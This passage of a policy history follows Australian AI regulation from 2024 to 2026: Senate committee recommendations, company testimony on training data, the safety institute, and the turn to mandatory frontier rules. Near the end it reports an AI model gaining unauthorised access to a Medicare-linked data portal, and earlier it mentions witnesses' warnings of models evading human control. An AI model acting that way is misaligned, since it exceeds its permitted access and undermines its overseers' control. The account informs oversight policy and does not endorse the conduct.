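| Work (5–7) | Treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk; apply health and safety law to it; consult workers and employers | Opposed the first; supported the second for genuine safety risks; supported the third |
| Creative work (8–10) | Keep consulting creators; make developers disclose and pay for the copyright works they train on; consider payment for AI outputs based on such works | Opposed breaches of copyright; urged developers to be open; supported consultation on payment |
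| Automated decisions (11–12) | A right to information about important automated decisions; consistent rules and a monitoring body for government use | Awaited a government consultation |
| Infrastructure (13) | A coordinated approach to its growth | Supported |

The committee chose Option 3, a single Act. It rejected Option 1 because separate amendments would leave gaps and inconsistent rules, and parliament would have to keep updating many laws as the technology changed. It saw merit in Option 2 but thought a single Act would give wider coverage and better coordination. Parliament could still amend particular laws where needed. The committee conceded that an Act might duplicate existing duties but judged the benefits greater.

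It also argued that an Act would match what the European Union, Canada, Britain and the United States were doing or planning, but of these, only the European Union had an AI Act in force. Canada's bill was still before its parliament, Britain had announced one but not introduced it, and the American federal government was relying on an executive order.

Industry groups mostly still preferred to start from existing law. DIGI, which represents digital companies, noted that many uses of AI were already regulated and wanted the government to clarify and strengthen those rules first. The Financial Services Council warned against red tape where an industry already had its own rules. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based regulation but argued that it should remain flexible.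 Some public bodies had similar views. Lorraine Finlay, the human rights commissioner, pointed out that discrimination law already applies to new technology, and suggested new rules only where there were gaps. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, preferred Option 2 in its *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* because a separate AI regulator might cause duplication and confusion.

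McGrath and Reynolds wanted an AI Act only for gaps that amendments to existing laws could not fill, because they expected such an Act to hold back productivity when growth was already close to nil. But they called AI an unprecedented threat to privacy and copyright, and called the government's "complete inaction" a disgrace.

Their test is reasonable, but part of the department's case arguably meets it. Few existing laws cover how a company trains a model, so parliament would have to write any duties on training from scratch, whichever law it put them in. This is a good argument against relying on Option 1 alone. It is a weaker argument for choosing Option 3 over Option 2, because Option 2 could impose the same duties. For that choice, the committee relied mostly on its preference for a single coordinated scheme.

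### How the law would classify a language model

The committee's second and third recommendations concerned the definition of high-risk AI. The committee reasoned that a list alone might omit dangerous new uses and that principles alone might leave companies uncertain, so it proposed principles with an open-ended list of examples. Both the Law Council and the Tech Council of Australia supported this approach. The list would include general-purpose models, such as large language models.

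Suppose a company releases a large language model and advertises it as a writing assistant. Under principles alone, the company would have to work out which uses it could foresee and how much harm each might do. Helping with emails is low-risk, but an employer might use the same model to reject job applicants, which could amount to discrimination. The company might argue that its terms forbid this, or that the employer alone is responsible. A regulator might disagree, perhaps after the model had rejected thousands of people.

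If language models were on the list, the company would know before release that the guardrails applied. It would have to test the model, keep records and tell the employer about the model's limits. The employer would still have to assess its own use of the model under the principles.

McGrath and Reynolds thought the list was redundant because sufficiently robust principles would already cover every high-risk use. Their argument about coverage was reasonable, but the committee wanted certainty. Even if the principles and the list always led to the same answer, the list would make that answer clear earlier and leave less room for argument.

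A more serious difficulty is that the principles and the list may classify the same system differently. A small language model that a university builds to summarise its own library catalogue might be harmless under the principles but high-risk under the list. The department had warned that lists can include low-risk uses, and had suggested a threshold of computing power for general-purpose models. The committee set no threshold, and responded to complaints about cost by saying that firms able to develop such models could afford to comply. That argument is more convincing for Google than for the university. Startup Daily reported that Sheldon had ChatGPT, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini in mind.

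### The questioning of Google, Meta and Amazon

The committee's impatience with the largest developers came partly from its attempts to find out what data they used to train their models. All three companies said they used publicly available information and that website owners could block their data collection with a robots.txt file, which left it to owners to opt out. When senators then asked about the personal data the companies hold through their other services, the companies gave much less information.

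Amazon confirmed that it had used a "limited number" of recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, to improve the service. When asked about material on Kindle, Audible and Prime Video, it said it did not disclose specific sources. Google promised not to train on business customers' data in its Cloud and Workspace products without permission. But when the committee sent a list of 28 Google products and asked which had supplied user data, Google repeated that it trained only on publicly available data and referred senators to its privacy policy.

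Meta was more forthcoming about public posts, saying it had trained on those shared on Facebook and Instagram as far back as 2007. It would not say whether it used private messages on Messenger or WhatsApp. It said it excluded the accounts of people under 18, but did not answer questions about children's photos posted by their parents, or about posts that users who were now adults had made as children. When senators asked how anyone in 2007 could knowingly have agreed to train a technology that did not yet exist, Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's director of global privacy policy, replied, "I can't speak to what people did or did not know."

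McGrath and Reynolds noted that the companies responded to questions about copyright by not answering, saying that nobody could build these models without copyright works, or saying they had used too much data to know. The committee also cited Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in May 2024 scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini at 47 and Amazon's Titan at 41.

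The report's chapter on regulation lists the companies' "disappointing avoidance" of questions among the reasons to class general-purpose models as high-risk. The companies' answers also strengthened the case for the ninth recommendation, that developers disclose the copyright works they use and pay for them. Secrecy about data is a good reason to require disclosure, but it is a weaker reason to class a model as high-risk, because a company can be secretive about a harmless product. The committee also cited the breadth of the models' possible uses, which is a better argument for extra testing.

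The committee called the use of creators' work "unprecedented theft", while McGrath and Reynolds wrote of "potential violations" of copyright law. Members from every side of the committee criticised the companies' lack of openness.

### Work and automated decisions

The parties disagreed more about work. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, told the committee that employers were using AI to monitor keystrokes and emails and track staff by camera, which it called dehumanising. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* also mentions that France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for intrusive monitoring of warehouse staff. Amazon said it did not use that technology in Australia. Nicholas Davis, a professor who had studied nurses, retail workers and public servants, said employers rarely consulted workers about AI, although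 workers were well placed to notice when it might hurt someone.

McGrath and Reynolds rejected the description of monitoring as dehumanising. They also opposed the recommendation to treat some workplace AI as high-risk, saying that not every use of AI at work deserves that label. But the recommendation covered only AI that affects people's rights at work. It would apply to a system that decides whom to dismiss, but not normally to an employee's use of a chatbot to draft a memo.

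The committee recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body to monitor them. These recommendations drew partly on the royal commission into Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money unlawfully from welfare recipients. The Australian Government (2026) did not reply to either of the committee's reports until sixteen months after the second.

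### What the Greens and Pocock added

Shoebridge was "a little disappointed" that the committee had concentrated on high-risk AI, because everyday uses also carry some risk. For the Australian Greens, he proposed consultation on a national AI strategy covering investment, the workforce and the environment. He also wanted guidance against unfair contracts in the creative industries. Witnesses had said that companies were interpreting old agreements, some signed before generative AI existed, as permission to copy a performer's voice or train models on it. The committee's recommendations on copyright would not necessarily help a performer who had signed such a contract.

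The Greens wanted government to make decisions without human involvement only where the decision would leave the people concerned better off. A computer could approve a benefit, for example, but not cancel one. Finally, they proposed a plan for the environmental effects of AI, with new building standards for data centres, incentives to use renewable energy, and public reporting on energy and water.

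*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) supported all of Sheldon's recommendations but called for several of them sooner. Pocock asked for a bill on mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period, and for the government to bring forward its Electoral Communications Bill with an added ban on AI in election material. He also proposed amending the Copyright Act to clarify how it applies to generative AI, funding enforcement, and creating a register of copyright works. Australian copyright does not depend on registration, so the register would mainly have helped creators prove what they owned. Creators would still have needed developers to reveal which works had been used.

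## Frontier risk, the safety institute and the fate of the guardrails, 2024 to 2026

The Senate committee heard a great deal about elections, work and copyright, but two witnesses on 16 August 2024 were worried about AI models that nobody had yet built. Greg Sadler ran Good Ancestors, the advocacy group that told the committee what Australia had promised at Bletchley. Soroush Pour ran Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both wanted an Australian AI safety institute, a public body that would test such models and advise the government on their risks.

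### The hearing of 16 August 2024

Pour warned that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety", and that the outcome could be catastrophic if the government failed to deal with them. Australians for AI Safety's campaign release about the hearing, *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, says his company's work covered election manipulation, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. The committee later gave similar examples when it defined frontier AI in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1*: systems that could be used to design chemical weapons, exploit weaknesses in safety-critical software or produce persuasive disinformation at scale, or that could evade human control.

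Pour added that an institute would help create a new export industry. He had a commercial interest in this, since governments that want models tested may hire firms like his. But his warning did not depend on the export argument, and a joint submission from more than 40 Australian AI experts had asked for an institute.

Sadler praised Australia's existing National AI Centre but objected that it was there to promote adoption, which gave it a "competing requirement with safety". Officials whose job is to persuade businesses to use AI are badly placed to announce that a popular product is dangerous. He wanted a separate institute modelled on Britain's. The British institute opened in November 2023 to test the most capable models and study their risks, and it has no power to regulate.

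Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* says an institute should evaluate advanced systems, promote research on frontier safety and work with its counterparts abroad. The group also wanted Australia's biosecurity import rules to require safety screening of synthetic DNA. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would still need to obtain the genetic material, so screening could stop them even if the model's developer had not.

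David Pocock was sympathetic to the idea of an institute and concerned that Ed Husic, the industry minister, kept appointing temporary expert groups without taking steps towards a lasting body. After witnesses described what Britain and Canada were spending on their institutes, Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me." Lee Hickin of Microsoft also told the senators that Australia would benefit from joining the other countries with institutes. His support suggests that large developers did not see such a body as a threat, perhaps because it could not compel them to act.

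Australia had also joined the Seoul Declaration at an international AI summit in May 2024. Australians for AI Safety said this committed the country to "create or expand" safety institutes. That was a generous reading, because the signatories only supported one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programs or other relevant institutions, and the declaration set no deadline. Even so, Husic had not said how Australia would approach the matter.

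### Catastrophic risk in the final report

The committee included the warnings in its final report that November. Muscat (2024) reported in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* that the committee found AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because nobody fully understood its capabilities. The committee made 13 recommendations, but none was for a safety institute. It relied instead on its proposed AI Act, which would have covered general-purpose models.

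Only Pocock asked for one. In his additional comments, he said the government should fund a "national AI safety centre" in the next budget. He quoted Sadler's evidence in support but did not say how large the centre should be.

The committee recommended an Act but not a safety institute, and for a time the government provided neither. A law can require a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but officials who cannot run such tests themselves have to take the developer's word for the result. An institute can find the dangerous ability, though it has no power to stop the developer from releasing the model. The AI Expert Group's term ended in September 2024, the same month the government published its voluntary safety standard for business. No bill on the mandatory guardrails followed before parliament was dissolved in March 2025, and that month's budget did not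 fund an institute.

### Two more inquiries in early 2025

Two other committees reported on AI in the last weeks of that parliament. The House employment and education committee had studied how digital technology was changing workplaces. Much like the Senate committee, it wanted the government to class AI used in employment decisions, such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, as high-risk. It also wanted stronger duties on employers to consult workers, and limits on what they could do with workers' data.

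The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which examines government agencies' spending and performance, had looked at the public service's own use of AI. Linda Burney, its chair, said agencies needed rules for assessing both AI's promise and its "inherent and significant risks", according to Medianet (2025). Her committee recommended adding detailed questions about AI to the annual census of public servants to show how much staff used and understood it. It also gave the government 12 months to set up a working group on what mandatory rules and legislation federal agencies would need.

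The committee made a more ambitious proposal for parliament itself. It recommended a law to create a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, which would provide "effective and continuous" oversight, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. The select committee on AI had ceased to exist once it reported, so its members could not ask the government what it had done with their advice. A statutory committee could have done so, and would have built up knowledge of a technology that changes between inquiries. Parliament was dissolved soon afterwards, and the new parliament did not create such a committee in 2025.

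### A new minister and the advice to pause

Labor won the election of May 2025 with a much larger majority in the House. Husic lost his place in the ministry when Labor's factions redistributed positions, and Tim Ayres, a senator from New South Wales, took over the industry portfolio. The guardrails had been Husic's project, and Ayres inherited the results of the consultation without having promised the guardrails himself.

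In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing law had found where the gaps were. In its interim report on data and digital technology, it estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that poorly designed regulation could reduce the gain. The commission said rules specific to AI should be a last resort, for harms that general laws could not be made to cover.

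There are good arguments for this. Existing law already covers many uses of AI, as industry groups argued in 2024, and existing regulators know their industries. Australia is also a small market that imports most of its advanced AI, so unusual local requirements might lead developers to release products there late or not at all.

Husic, now on the backbench, continued to call for an economy-wide AI Act. The commission wanted a search for gaps in the law, but the government had already identified a large gap in preventing harm before it happens in its interim response of January 2024. The Senate committee's case against amending laws one field at a time also still applied.

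The commission's approach works best for harms that already have a regulator. It is less convincing for the dangers Pour described, because no Australian agency was responsible for checking whether a language model could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control. Reviewing existing laws one at a time could easily miss a risk that none of them covers. However, most of the ten guardrails concerned ordinary high-risk uses rather than frontier models, so the commission could accept Pour's warning and still doubt that the whole package was necessary.

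### The institute and the National AI Plan

In late November 2025, fifteen months after the hearing, the government announced it would create an Australian AI Safety Institute. Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate new AI capabilities, publish research, work with foreign institutes and advise where laws might need updating. Ayres described the institute as the government's "hub of AI safety expertise".

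The institute matched much of what Good Ancestors had asked for, but its remit was wider. Sadler had wanted a body that concentrated on frontier models, while the ministers also expected theirs to help uphold legal standards of fairness and transparency. They said it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounded like an enforcement power. The government later said that the institute "will not be a regulator". It could tell the privacy or consumer regulator about a problem, but only those agencies could act, and only under existing laws.

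The reaction was friendly. Mark Anderson, Microsoft Australia's national security officer, thought independent expert advice would be critical to making effective rules, according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

A week later, on 2 December 2025, the government published its National AI Plan. Its three goals were to capture the economic opportunity through data centres, investment and local industry, to spread the benefits through training and wider adoption, and to keep Australians safe. The plan included neither the mandatory guardrails nor an AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms, and promised "targeted laws where needed".

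The 2024 proposals paper had set out three options. The plan was closest to the first, which the Senate committee had rejected, but it was weaker because it didn't list the laws to amend or set a date for amending them. Developers could still choose whether to follow the voluntary standard.

### The government's reply to the Senate committee

The government tabled its reply to the committee on 1 April 2026. It grouped the recommendations by subject and described its policies on each, without saying which recommendations it accepted or rejected (Australian Government, 2026). Readers have to infer its decision on the AI Act from its statement that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks.

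The reply put the institute's funding at $29.8 million over four years, then $7.9 million a year. Canada had promised its institute C$50 million over five years, roughly the same per head. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, about six times Australia's four-year total. The Australian funding could pay for a small team of specialists, but the institute would struggle to match AI companies' salaries or test many models thoroughly.

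To address the gravest dangers, the government promised that the institute would monitor and test frontier models. It also reported that the Department of Home Affairs expected AI to "almost certainly amplify and reshape" existing threats to national security and perhaps create unknown ones. The department was coordinating a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology, the area in which Good Ancestors had wanted DNA screening. In an emergency, the government would use its general crisis management framework. In its reply, the government announced no duty on frontier developers to test their models, share the results or report accidents, although the committee had wanted the law to cover such models.

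The section on jobs relied on evidence that was already old. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government research agency, had found that only 4 per cent of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation, and it expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away. But it had based these findings on the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By April 2026 much more capable systems were in use, so the forecast was a poor guide to how long workers had to prepare.

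The government had done more about some of the committee's other concerns. It had ruled out a copyright exception that would have let developers train on Australian works without permission, and it was consulting on licences and a cheaper way to bring small copyright claims. Its three copyright priorities did not include the duty to disclose training data that the committee had recommended. The government was still developing a legal framework for its own use of automated decisions. From December 2026, the Privacy Act would require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they used personal information in substantially automated decisions.

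It left changes to electoral law until another committee had reviewed the 2025 election. A federal taskforce on electoral integrity had concluded that AI did not interfere with the running of that election and probably did not affect Australians' trust in the results.

### The return of mandatory rules

The policy of relying on existing law lasted a little over seven months. On 15 July 2026 Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, and he expected to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The standards would cover data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creators. Albanese treated regulation as a question of sovereignty as well as safety, warning against leaving the country's security in the hands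 of "foreign monopolies".

Five days later the government released a list of priorities for protecting consumers from AI. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the renewed energy but described the priorities as "mostly old policy initiatives" that the government had neglected for months or years. He thought AI safety was an awkward name for them. The list included a framework for automated decisions in government, which ministers had promised after the Robodebt inquiry.

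Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026) presented it as a Coalition initiative that the government had backed. That claim had some basis, since Labor and the Greens had voted down James McGrath's proposal for a similar committee in 2023. The new committee was temporary, although Burney's committee had recommended a permanent one.

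In September OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to the new committee in October. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that would let staff stop training if a model used the internet in ways it was not supposed to, and he supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote that it was "disappointing" that members had not asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reported that when Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, the Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied harder questions himself.

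The committee had already sent Albanese its early advice in a letter on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That would give the government some leverage, but only over companies that wanted to train there. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's worry about interference.

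On 10 November Albanese promised a regulator and mandatory standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Those that failed to comply would face significant penalties. Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of AI cyber breaches, including one to consider making companies report misaligned behaviour by their models.

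These duties resemble several of the 2024 guardrails, but they apply only to developers of the most advanced models, not to an employer that uses software to rank job applicants. The Medicare breach helps explain the change. Existing law had not prevented the intrusion, and the company responsible told the government about it three months late.

The joint committee published its final report later that month, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported an AI safety regulator and wanted penalties for companies that failed to pay creators whose work they used for training, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also asked parliament to set up a dedicated committee to monitor AI, more than 18 months after Burney's committee had asked for one.
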